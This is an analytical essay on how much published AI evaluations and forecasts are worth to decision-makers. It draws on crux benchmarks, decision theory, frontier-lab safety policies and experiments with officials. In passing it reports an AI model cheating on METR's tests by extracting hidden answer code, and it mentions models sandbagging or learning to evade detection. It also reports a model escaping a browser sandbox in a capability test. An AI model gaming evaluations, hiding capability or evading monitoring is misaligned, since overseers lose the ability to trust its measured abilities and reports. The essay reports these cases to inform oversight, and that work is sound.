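The eight models' scores correlated closely (0.90) with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, though eight models is a small sample. Their margin over chance was much less impressive. Because prices move all the time, a crux that resolved at a random hour would still score 0.007 bits. Only Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored significantly higher than that, and the significance tests did not correct for the number of models.

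The ranking of the models also depends on the scoring measure. When the researchers scored the same cruxes by the fall in entropy, which in theory has the same average as the KL divergence, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from last place to fourth and GPT-5.4 fell from third to sixth. They prefer the KL divergence because it usually varies less between samples when beliefs change little. Even so, 293 questions are evidently too few to rank the models reliably.

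The Louvre question shows how much a crux's score depends on timing. Several models generated cruxes about whether police would arrest or identify a suspect. When the news of two arrests came on October 25, the price rose from about 24 to 43 cents, and those cruxes scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when bettors already expected them, so it scored 0.002 bits. Likewise, if a developer had already hinted at the result of an AI assessment, the market would barely move on the day of publication, and the method would attribute most of the price change to the hint.

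The researchers acknowledge that a price may also move because of other news on the same day. Beliefs can also change without becoming more accurate. To check for this, the researchers gave three other AI models the resolved cruxes and asked them to forecast the larger questions. The models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176 when they had the answers to Opus 4.6's cruxes. GPT-5.4's cruxes had moved the market nearly as much but improved the forecasts only a little. Many of GPT-5.4's cruxes concerned announcements and statements of intent, which may move a price without being strong evidence of what will happen.

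A simpler check gave a weaker result. Across all eight models, the crux resolved yes in 32.4% of cases where the larger question resolved yes, and in 29.5% of cases where it resolved no. The difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The check is crude because a yes on an informative crux can make the larger event either more or less likely, and the two kinds of crux cancel each other out. Still, it does not independently support the idea that a typical crux in the benchmark carried much information about the outcome.

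### When the two rankings agree

Suppose the regulator could read a report that would move her probability from 0.2 to either 0.05 or 0.24. For the average to stay at 0.2, she must give the rise a 79% chance. The report would provide about 0.03 bits of information on average, or 4.7% of the maximum, which would put it second in the table of extinction questions. But neither result would move her probability past 0.25, her threshold for acting, so the report has no decision value. A report that would move her to 0.15 or 0.30 provides less information but is more useful to her, because she would act at 0.30.

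The table compares these reports with the two tests from the previous section, both for her and for the regulator who fears a harm of 200 and so has a threshold of 0.05.

| Source of information | Bits | Worth if the harm is 40 | Worth if the harm is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.28 | 4 | 0 |
| More sensitive test | 0.17 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Report leading to 0.05 or 0.24 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
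| Report leading to 0.15 or 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.67 | 0 |

For the second regulator, ranking by bits puts a useless test above the only source that would help. Bits also don't convert to decision value at a fixed rate. The first regulator gains about 15 per bit from the original test, about 31 per bit from the last report in the table, and nothing from the report above it. If she had started at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the original test would have given her more information (0.38 bits) but would have had no value for her decision.

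The highest-scoring questions in *Conditional Trees* can also leave a decision unchanged. One superforecaster would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life, and lower it to about 0.05% if that didn't happen. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.01%, this person should take it today and keep it up after either answer. The question therefore has no bearing on that choice, even though it scores 25% of the maximum. For a more burdensome precaution, worth taking only above 1%, the answer could change the decision.

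A yes-or-no result is useful only to people whose action threshold lies between the two probabilities it could lead to. Entropy counts the gains of people with every possible threshold. To see this, set the harm to 1 again, so that c is both cost and threshold. Someone with probability p would gain min(c, p) − pc from perfect information. Divide this by c(1 − c) and add it up over all thresholds:

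- The thresholds below p contribute −(1 − p) ln(1 − p).
- The thresholds above p contribute −p ln p.

Their sum is the entropy of p in nats, which can be converted to bits by dividing by ln 2. The expected fall in entropy is therefore the decision value of the information, summed over all thresholds with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). This is the logarithmic score's version of the earlier result for the Brier score. A threshold of 0.01 gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5.

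So ranking by bits is right for a publisher whose readers have thresholds spread out in this way and similar amounts at stake. It is also right for a reader whose loss is the logarithmic score, such as a forecaster in a tournament that uses it. Amin and colleagues likewise treat mutual information (the expected fall in entropy) as a special case of decision value.

Rankings by bits and by decision value can't conflict if one source is a garbled version of the other, because garbling never increases either. For example, the newspaper's unreliable account of the regulator's test carries 0.16 bits, while the test itself carries 0.28. For most other pairs of assessments, a publisher can't tell from the scores in bits alone which one a particular reader needs.

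Even if an institute knows only one of the decisions its evaluation will inform, the evaluation's value for that decision can serve as a minimum. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) considers someone who faces a second, separate decision, with the payoffs from the two added together. Information is worth at least as much to her as it would be with the first decision alone. If an evaluation is worth 4 to the regulator, and other officials can use it for unrelated choices without affecting hers, its total value is at least 4, provided that everyone makes the best use of what they learn.

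## What must be assumed about how decision-makers respond

The safeguards test is worth 4 to the regulator only if she reads the result, draws the right conclusion and acts on it. To work out what publishing the test is worth, an institute has to estimate how likely she and every other reader are to do all three. Most readers who fail to do so get nothing from the test, but some respond so badly that they would have been better off if nobody had published it.

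### Adding up the readers

The regulator gets the full value of a test result only if she sees it, understands what the test measured and how often the test is wrong, gives the result enough weight to change her mind, is free to require safeguards, and requires them before the model is released. The first condition concerns reach, and the others concern responsiveness.

Let a be the chance that all five conditions hold for a particular reader, and V the value of the test to that reader if they do. The value of publishing is then the sum over all n readers:

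value = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + aₙVₙ

If the regulator has a 30% chance of seeing the result and acting on it properly, she contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to this sum instead of 4. Her chance can be this low even if she isn't unusually careless, because all five conditions must hold. If each has a 79% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, all five hold only 31% of the time.

Multiplying the average chance of responding by the average value of a response can give the wrong total, because the readers most likely to respond may have the least use for the test. Suppose five specialists each have a 90% chance of responding but no decision to make, so their responses are worth 0, while the regulator has a 30% chance of responding and a response worth 4. The average chance is 80% and the average value is 4/6, which for six readers gives a total of 3.2. The true total is 30% of 4, or 1.2.

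The formula assumes that readers who don't respond properly do what they would have done anyway, and that one reader's choice doesn't affect another's losses. It also requires a value of *a* for each reader. Experiments with officials can provide some of this information, but an institute usually has to guess the rest.

### Readers who react too little

Under-reaction is easiest to model with odds. The regulator's prior of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.25. A dangerous model is eight times as likely as a safe one to test positive (80% against 10%), so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying her odds by 8 gives 2, which is a probability of 0.67. For a reader who reacts too little, the likelihood ratio can be raised to a power k between 0 and 1:

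new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^k

| k | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 |

Her threshold for acting is 0.25, and a positive result takes her past it if k is above about 0.14. Under-reacting does no harm unless k falls below that point, where the test loses all its value to her. If a survey found that officials had moved only from 0.2 to 0.3, they would still have made every decision correctly, even though they might seem to have ignored most of the evidence.

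Readers whose priors are further from the threshold have less room for error. If the regulator's prior is 0.1, k must be at least 0.53 for a positive result to change her mind. If her prior is 0.4, she requires safeguards by default, and k must be at least 0.46 for a negative result to make her drop them.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) measured how people react to evidence of different strengths. In an experiment, 500 people received signals about which of two equally likely states was true. They changed their estimates too little when a signal should have raised the probability of one state to two thirds or more, and too much when it should have raised it to less than 60%. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The same pattern appeared in sports betting and stock options, where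 far more money was at stake.

If signal strength means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, their estimates imply that a typical participant would move from a probability of 0.2 to about 0.54 after the regulator's positive result. That is well short of 0.67 but far above 0.25, so the under-reaction seen in the laboratory would not stop the regulator from acting. But an official who distrusts the institute, or who has promised her minister a quick release, could have a much lower k than someone guessing in an experiment.

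### Readers who react too much

A reader who overrates weak evidence can also cross the threshold when she shouldn't. The report that was equally likely to move the regulator's probability to 0.24 or 0.16 was worth nothing to her. If she treats it as twice as strong as it is, the worrying result raises her probability to about 0.29. She then pays 10 for safeguards when the expected harm without them is 9.6, so the report raises her expected loss from 8 to 8.2.

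False reassurance can cause much larger losses. Suppose another regulator loses only 5 by requiring safeguards. His threshold is 5/40 = 0.125, so with a prior of 0.2 he requires them by default. He then sees the result of a weaker test, which catches only 30% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test clears 14 of those along with 72 of the 80 safe ones. A negative result should therefore lower his probability that the model is dangerous only to 14/86, or about 0.16. This is still above his threshold, so he should keep the safeguards.

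If he takes the negative result as an all-clear, he pays for safeguards on the 14 models that test positive and suffers the harm from the 14 dangerous ones that test negative. Seeing the test raises his expected loss from 5 per model to 6.3, since his total loss is 14 × 5 + 14 × 40 = 630.

The regulator whose safeguards cost 10 loses nothing by making the same mistake, because she would release the model after a negative result anyway. The weak test is worth 1 to her because it sometimes gives her a correct warning. If both regulators read it and take a negative result as an all-clear, publishing it does 0.3 more harm than good.

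His mistake is easy to make, because he may well suppose that the test catches 80% of dangerous models. If it did, a negative result would lower his probability that the model is dangerous to 0.05, and he would be right to drop the safeguards. He needs to know how often the test misses dangerous models, which is often unknown for AI evaluations.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can show that a system has a capability but can't show that it lacks one. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The model is old, but testers of any model face the same problem if they haven't found the best way to use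 it. A system might also underperform on purpose.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list what a reader has to accept before treating a model's failure at dangerous tasks as evidence of safety. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, chosen tasks that a dangerous model could not fail, and drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions. They accept that a negative result could in principle rule out misuse if the evaluators are better than any attacker at getting the model to do dangerous tasks. This might be possible if only the evaluators have a version without safety training.

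### Three figures for one model

Even an expert reader would struggle to interpret the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. On June 26, METR (2026) reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

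| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A company that planned to hand week-long projects to a model once its horizon passed 40 hours would refuse based on the first row and go ahead based on the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and that the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

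METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It looked at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and at the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Readers should therefore give METR's written judgment much more weight than any of the numbers, but headlines are more likely to include the numbers.

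The cheating is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A reader who assumes that less cheating is always good news could change her belief in the wrong direction, which would be a negative k in the model above.

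The weight the post deserves depends partly on METR's independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood that this review was only a check for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

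### Deciding in advance what to do

Readers have less room to misjudge a result if they decide beforehand what they will do about it. Disaster relief agencies have the most experience with this. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk et al., 2015) describes how aid agencies regularly waste the time between a warning and a disaster. Forecasters gave 11 months of warning before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia, but donors supplied only 47% of the humanitarian appeal during several months of urgent warnings. Funding exceeded the original request within two months of the famine declaration, but by then conditions had worsened so much that the agencies needed nearly twice as much.

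Coughlan de Perez and colleagues attribute the delay to a lack of money for early action and to unclear responsibility. Officials also fear blame if they act and the disaster doesn't come. In a British flood-warning pilot, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, or 25%. By the cost-loss rule, that rate justifies any measure that costs less than a quarter of the loss it would prevent. But British emergency responders said they could do no more than raise awareness unless warnings were right at least 70% of the time.

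Under forecast-based financing, an agency decides on the threshold, the action, the funding and the person responsible before any forecast arrives, so when a forecast passes the threshold, the money is available and someone has orders to spend it. The German Red Cross' *Together We Stand Forecast based Financing* says disaster managers won't take the blame for a false alarm, because they were following a standard procedure. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and released almost $120 million. These figures show that the commitments lead to action, but they don't measure how much harm the action prevented.

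In the regulator's case, a commitment like this would ensure that she gave the result enough weight, was free to act on it and acted in time. If she still had a 79% chance of seeing the result and a 79% chance of understanding it, but then always acted on it, her overall chance of acting would rise from 31% to 62%. The test would be worth about 2.5 to her, twice as much as before.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

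AI developers have made similar commitments about their own evaluations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability in a dangerous area, and also during development if a model reaches Critical capability. OpenAI has more discretion than an aid agency whose forecast releases money automatically. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

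The framework faced its hardest test so far in August 2026. On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. The company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it had begun monitoring all agentic use of the model.

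On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly block ordinary users' legitimate work, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

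We can learn little from this case about the value of publishing assessments, even though an assessment seems to have changed a major decision. A developer could leave its model untested, test it privately, or test it and publish the result. The effect of the assessment is the difference between the first two situations, and the effect of publishing is the difference between the last two. If a developer faced the regulator's choice and acted on its own test, its expected loss would fall from 8 to 4 before it published anything.

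OpenAI's stricter controls were mostly an effect of the assessment rather than of its publication. In its August 7 post, OpenAI presents them as a response to the internal evaluation, and says it went public for a separate reason, to be transparent with the public and security researchers. Any effect of publishing would have to come from people outside the company, such as software firms strengthening their defences after reading the announcement, or from OpenAI's own expectation of publishing, since a company may find a result harder to ignore if it expects to announce it. OpenAI's account gives no way to measure the effect of that expectation.

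The assessment was also not the only reason decision-makers acted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency about safeguards to both the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. *Path to Astra* links a two-week pause in some frontier training to that incident, which did not involve Astra. Crediting the pause to the Critical designation would therefore overstate the evaluation's effect.

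### Anthropic's pause pledge

When a commitment is hard to keep, the company that made it has a reason not to find evidence that would trigger it. Anthropic used to describe its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. The pledge was always conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its standards if competitors didn't match them.

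Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the pledge. The company argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. This doesn't show that the incentive affected the finding, but such an incentive could do the most damage when judgments are subjective.

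The safeguards example shows how much such an incentive could reduce a test's value. Suppose a commitment guarantees that the regulator will act on every positive result, but the people running the test become so reluctant to report danger that it catches only 30% of dangerous models instead of 80%. The test is then worth 1 to her, less than the 1.2 she would get from an honest test that she acted on only 30% of the time.

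Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and either it has a significant lead or all its leading competitors can make that argument. Version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted in July, still includes an appendix on competitors. In April, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Under the old policy, a bad enough result was supposed to stop Anthropic. Now the company could publish a bad result and carry on, so more of the result's value depends on how governments, customers and rivals respond. Williams and Freund doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction as a pause. But they had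 thought a pause unlikely anyway, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He also felt some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work.

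### Forecasts for one decision-maker and for the public

Readers of a forecast about a decision must also be able to distinguish what the decision would cause from what it would indicate about the circumstances in which it was made. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single event. The model's forecast was 62% if the US legislated a pause in frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Its reasoning was that Congress would pass such a law only after some great shock, which would also make the damage more likely. A policymaker who saw only the figures might wrongly conclude that a pause would make disaster almost eight times as likely. The figures might be sensible for someone who learns that the law has passed, but they are useless to someone deciding whether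 to vote for it.

FutureSearch believes it can avoid this problem if four conditions hold:

- A specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about what would lead its members to agree, instead of what their decision would cause.
- That person supplies the context, such as a grant application and the sums under consideration.
- The decision is soon, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict how the world will change in the meantime.
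- The decision is hard to reverse. If Congress could pass next month the law it rejected this month, a forecast for "no law" is partly a forecast for "law, slightly later".

The company sells forecasts, and the conditions fit the customers it describes, such as a funder choosing between grants this month. It says the conditions come from practice rather than theory, and its main evidence that the method works is its own reading of the forecaster's reasoning. Still, the legislation example shows a real danger, and each condition removes an identifiable source of confusion.

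The first two conditions fail when the reader is the general public, because a published forecast has no single decision-maker and the publisher can't know every reader's options. For example, the effect of a donation depends on whether the donor gives anonymously or publicly, which might attract other funders. A publisher can partly make up for this by writing for one kind of decision and stating the options it has in mind.

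The other two conditions, that the decision is soon and that it is hard to reverse, can still hold when a forecast is public. A forecast published a week before a vote reaches legislators shortly before they decide, though a student who reads it may not have to choose for another two years. Who reads a forecast doesn't change how hard a decision is to reverse. A developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download can't take them back, whether it read a private forecast or a public one.

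These conditions matter much less for a capability evaluation. Whether Astra can break into a well-protected browser doesn't depend on who is asking or what they plan to do, so an institute can publish the answer without knowing who will read it. A forecast of what would happen if Congress passed a particular law is much easier for the public to misread than a capability result.

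## What experiments show about officials' response to evidence

Experiments can help an institute estimate how likely officials are to act on its assessments. Researchers show evidence to randomly chosen officials and compare their beliefs or choices with those of officials who saw something else or nothing. Random selection makes the groups similar at the start, so later differences between them are probably due to what they were shown. The experiments described here dealt with subjects such as preschool education, local taxes and housing, not AI.

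### What Brazilian officials would pay to know

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. Each of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities elects a mayor with wide powers over schools, health services and local taxes. The researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body whose conferences attract thousands of local officials.

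One experiment tested whether officials want research findings and believe them. In 2017 and 2018, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, nearly half of them mayors, each spent half an hour on a tablet during conference breaks. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. The tablet then offered to sell them the result of one of four randomised trials, from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan and the United States as a whole. Before buying, the official knew only the trial's location and sample size.

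Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and named the most they would give up for the result. The tablet then drew a number at random, and the official got the result in exchange for that many tickets if the number was no higher than their offer. Under these rules, officials could not gain by offering more or fewer tickets than the result was worth to them. The number drawn was usually zero, so 80–90% of officials got the result whatever they had offered. The researchers could therefore study the reactions of officials who were not especially keen to have it.

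Officials offered 45 tickets on average, worth about $36 at the rate at which some participants exchanged tickets for gift cards. That is less than 1% of a mayor's monthly wage, and officials were giving up their own chances of winning a prize, not municipal money. Still, 99% of them offered something, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them had a decision that depended on one foreign trial. Some were probably curious, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. However, officials whose municipalities had already run such a programme offered more, which shows some connection between the offers and real decisions.

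After seeing a trial's result, the average official moved their estimate about a third of the way toward it. The large American trial lowered the average estimate by 0.07 standard deviations, to 0.35, and the small Jamaican one raised it by 0.10, to 0.51. For comparison, officials were told that an extra year of high school in Brazil adds 0.2. The researchers never asked how sure officials were of their first estimates, so they can't say whether a third was too little.

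Individual officials differed widely from the average. About 28% did not change their estimate, 43% moved it part of the way toward the trial's result, 13% moved it past the result, and 15% moved it away from the result. The tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1, so some officials who seem not to have changed their estimate may have changed it slightly, and some who seem to have overshot may not have.

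Officials gave more weight to large trials than to small ones, but the difference was too small. If prior beliefs and trial results follow normal distributions and a trial's precision depends only on its sample size, the weight on the trial relative to the prior should rise in proportion to sample size. The Colombian trial was about 11 times as large as the Jamaican one, but its relative weight was only 1.8 times as high. The nationwide American trial was 38 times as large as the Michigan one, but its relative weight was only 5.4 times as high. Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether officials trusted the small trials too much or the large ones too little.

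### From a talk about tax letters to a policy

Officials who revise an estimate on a tablet may still not change policy. In their adoption experiment, Hjort and colleagues followed mayors for up to two years to study the use of letters reminding people to pay their taxes on time. Trials in several countries had found these inexpensive letters effective.

The sample was 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in Brasília in October and November 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, by email and text message to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, showed a sample letter, and presented the results of the trials, whose main estimate was that letters raise compliance by 12%. Mayors left with a printed summary. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Some never received the invitation because their contact details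 were out of date. Fewer than 1% of the other 937 mayors attended.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached a mayor or a senior tax official in 81% of them. About 32% of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited were using some form of reminder. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used reminders at the same 32% rate, the session led about 15% of those who would not have used them to do so.

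The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21 points. The result doesn't seem to come from mayors telling interviewers what they wanted to hear, because it was almost the same when the researchers analysed only the answers of tax officials, who had less reason to do so.

Attendance also changed beliefs about the letters. In municipalities without an invitation, people's estimates of the letters' effect were on average about 7 percentage points away from the 12% found in the trials. Attendance reduced this gap by 1.4 points, for tax officials as well as mayors, so the information had evidently spread within the town hall. An institute's assessment could likewise influence a minister through staff who read it, even if she never does.

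It is less clear whether the trial results themselves persuaded the mayors. Some may have acted only because they learned that reminder letters existed or started to think more about unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues found no increase in the use of financial incentives for payment, another common tax policy, which suggests the session did more than make mayors care about tax. But they accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. They also had no data on tax compliance, so the experiment measured reach, belief and action but not whether the municipalities collected more money.

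### The effect of the invitation alone

The figure of 10 points is the effect of attending, which the researchers could not control. They could only control who got an invitation, so they worked out the effect of attending from two comparisons:

effect of attending = (difference in adoption between invited and uninvited) ÷ (difference in attendance between invited and uninvited)

Being invited raised adoption by roughly 4 percentage points, which is the 10.3-point effect of attending multiplied by the difference in attendance, about 0.379. For every 1,000 mayors invited, about 380 attended and about 40 municipalities adopted a policy they would not otherwise have had. The confidence interval, scaled the same way, runs from about zero to 8 points.

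Publishing an assessment is more like sending the invitation than holding the session, because an institute can tell officials about its work but can't make them read it. The 4-point figure is therefore a better guide to the effect of publishing than the 10-point figure, since it includes the mayors who ignored the invitation. The researchers also later emailed the printed summary to invited mayors who had missed the session, and a few of them opened it. If any of them adopted the letters as a result, the formula behind the 10-point figure wrongly attributes that to the session. The 4-point figure correctly includes it, because the email was part of what invited mayors received.

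Ordinary publication may raise adoption by even less than 4 points. The mayors were already at a convention, a body they trusted had organised the session, and a speaker explained the results and answered questions. A report on a website has none of these advantages. If only 5% of the relevant officials saw it and they responded as the mayors at the session did, it would raise adoption by about half a point.

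Even if better publicity had persuaded every mayor to attend, adoption might have risen by less than 10 points, because the mayors who stayed away might have done less with the same information. Those who came were interested enough to give up 45 minutes, and they were more likely than the others to be young and to have a degree.

However, the experiment measured only the effect of one session. Research can also influence policy by slowly changing how people think about a subject, or by reaching donors and voters. Hjort and colleagues point out that their design does not capture these effects.

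### Good news and margins of error

Officials who read an assessment may react differently to welcome and unwelcome results, and may take too little account of how uncertain the results are. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested for both biases among 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government officials who ran or advised on programmes. The rest were researchers and staff of development banks and aid agencies.

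Participants used sliders to rate how likely an imaginary school programme was to have various effects. They then saw two imaginary studies of the programme and set the sliders again. The researchers chose at random whether the studies were more or less favourable than the participant expected, and whether they came with wide confidence intervals, narrow ones or none.

Good news roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move more than halfway towards the new results. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the studies and 1 means adopting their average, good news got 0.17 more weight than bad news. This estimate includes some answers slightly outside the scale, which could come from careless use of the sliders. Without those answers, the difference was 0.08 and not statistically significant.

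Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias in their beliefs experiment and found almost none. They estimated a difference of 0.02 in favour of good news, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. The gap between the two studies' estimates could therefore be due to chance, and the bias could be real but smaller than Vivalt and Coville's higher figure.

The evidence that officials neglect confidence intervals is weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculated how much more weight an ideal reasoner with the same prior as the participants would give to a precise study than to an imprecise one. In one of their three analyses, participants fell short of this by 0.12, a statistically significant shortfall. In the other two, the difference was not significant, and in one of those participants exceeded the ideal reasoner's figure.

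The researchers also simulated how both biases together would affect a typical participant who reads six studies. She would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an ideal reasoner would expect 4.1. Overconfidence would be the bigger problem, because she would be 95% sure that the effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should be 3.2 points wide.

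People took more notice of uncertainty when they allocated real money. In another part of the survey, 308 participants divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. Raising the estimated effects by one point increased the share for cash transfers by 7.1 points. Officials who are poor at adjusting their probabilities may still make fairly sensible choices.

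In a follow-up experiment, Vivalt and Coville tested whether describing the same uncertainty differently would help. They asked online workers, not officials, how many of their 100 tokens they would pay for a study that could help them win a bonus. The table compares the workers' offers with what an ideal reasoner with the same beliefs would pay.

| Description of the study's precision | Tokens for the most precise study | Tokens for the least precise study |
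|---|---|---|
| Ideal offer | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| 99% confidence interval | 24.0 | 18.5 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

The workers' offers all varied much less than they should have, but those based on sample size came closest to the ideal. The workers also paid more when the same study's precision was reported as a 99% interval instead of the equivalent 95% interval. Many apparently took the higher percentage as a sign of better evidence.

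### What makes officials recommend a programme

Real studies differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to know what an official is responding to. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) separated the effects by using imaginary programmes and setting each feature at random. In November 2025 they showed 1,713 local government employees in the United States four pairs of programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. A table listed 15 features of each programme, including its effect, its cost, how researchers had evaluated it and what local politicians thought of it. Respondents then chose which programme in each pair, if either, they would recommend.

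| Difference between descriptions | Rise in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing staff, budgets or programmes | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
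| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (not significant) |

Officials reasonably gave the most weight to the size of the effect, since they want programmes that work. But a large effect counted for just as much when it came from focus groups as from a randomised experiment. This is worrying because focus groups can't show that a programme caused anything, so officials should have discounted their results heavily. Respondents even rated the same evaluation method as more reliable when the effect was large. Because of this bias, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect, a surprising result can make weak evidence look strong.

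The way an effect was described also influenced recommendations. In the imaginary city, where 6% of low-income families faced eviction, a fall to 4.5% could be described as a drop of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation, or 25%. Describing a large effect as a percentage change raised the chance of a recommendation by more than 10 percentage points compared with either alternative. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast is also expressed as a relative change, which may attract more attention than the same result in other units.

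The researchers emailed about 228,000 people, and only 0.7% took part in the survey. Of the respondents, 2.5% were elected officials and 39% were frontline workers or other staff without a management role. People who answer a long survey about research are probably more interested in evidence than those who ignore the email, so the typical official may pay even less attention to methods than the respondents did.

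Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment that seems to show that officials respond to strong evidence. Four researchers at Michigan State University surveyed 232 elected local policymakers, including mayors, council members and school board officials. Each read either strong or weak evidence about two of four contentious policies, such as rent control and stand-your-ground laws. The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, while the weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence hardly changed it.

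These results are compatible because the two experiments varied their messages in different ways. Spohn and colleagues changed one line in a table of 15 and randomized the rest. The Michigan State team used real evidence, so its strong and weak messages differed in their sources, their sample sizes, and probably how definite their conclusions were. Any of these differences could have persuaded the officials. The Michigan State experiment shows that a good body of evidence can persuade elected politicians even on divisive subjects, but not that they were judging its methods.

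In earlier survey experiments, Nakajima asked American state and district education officials what kind of research they preferred. According to *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022), the officials cared more about whether findings would apply in a new setting than about whether the original study was sound.

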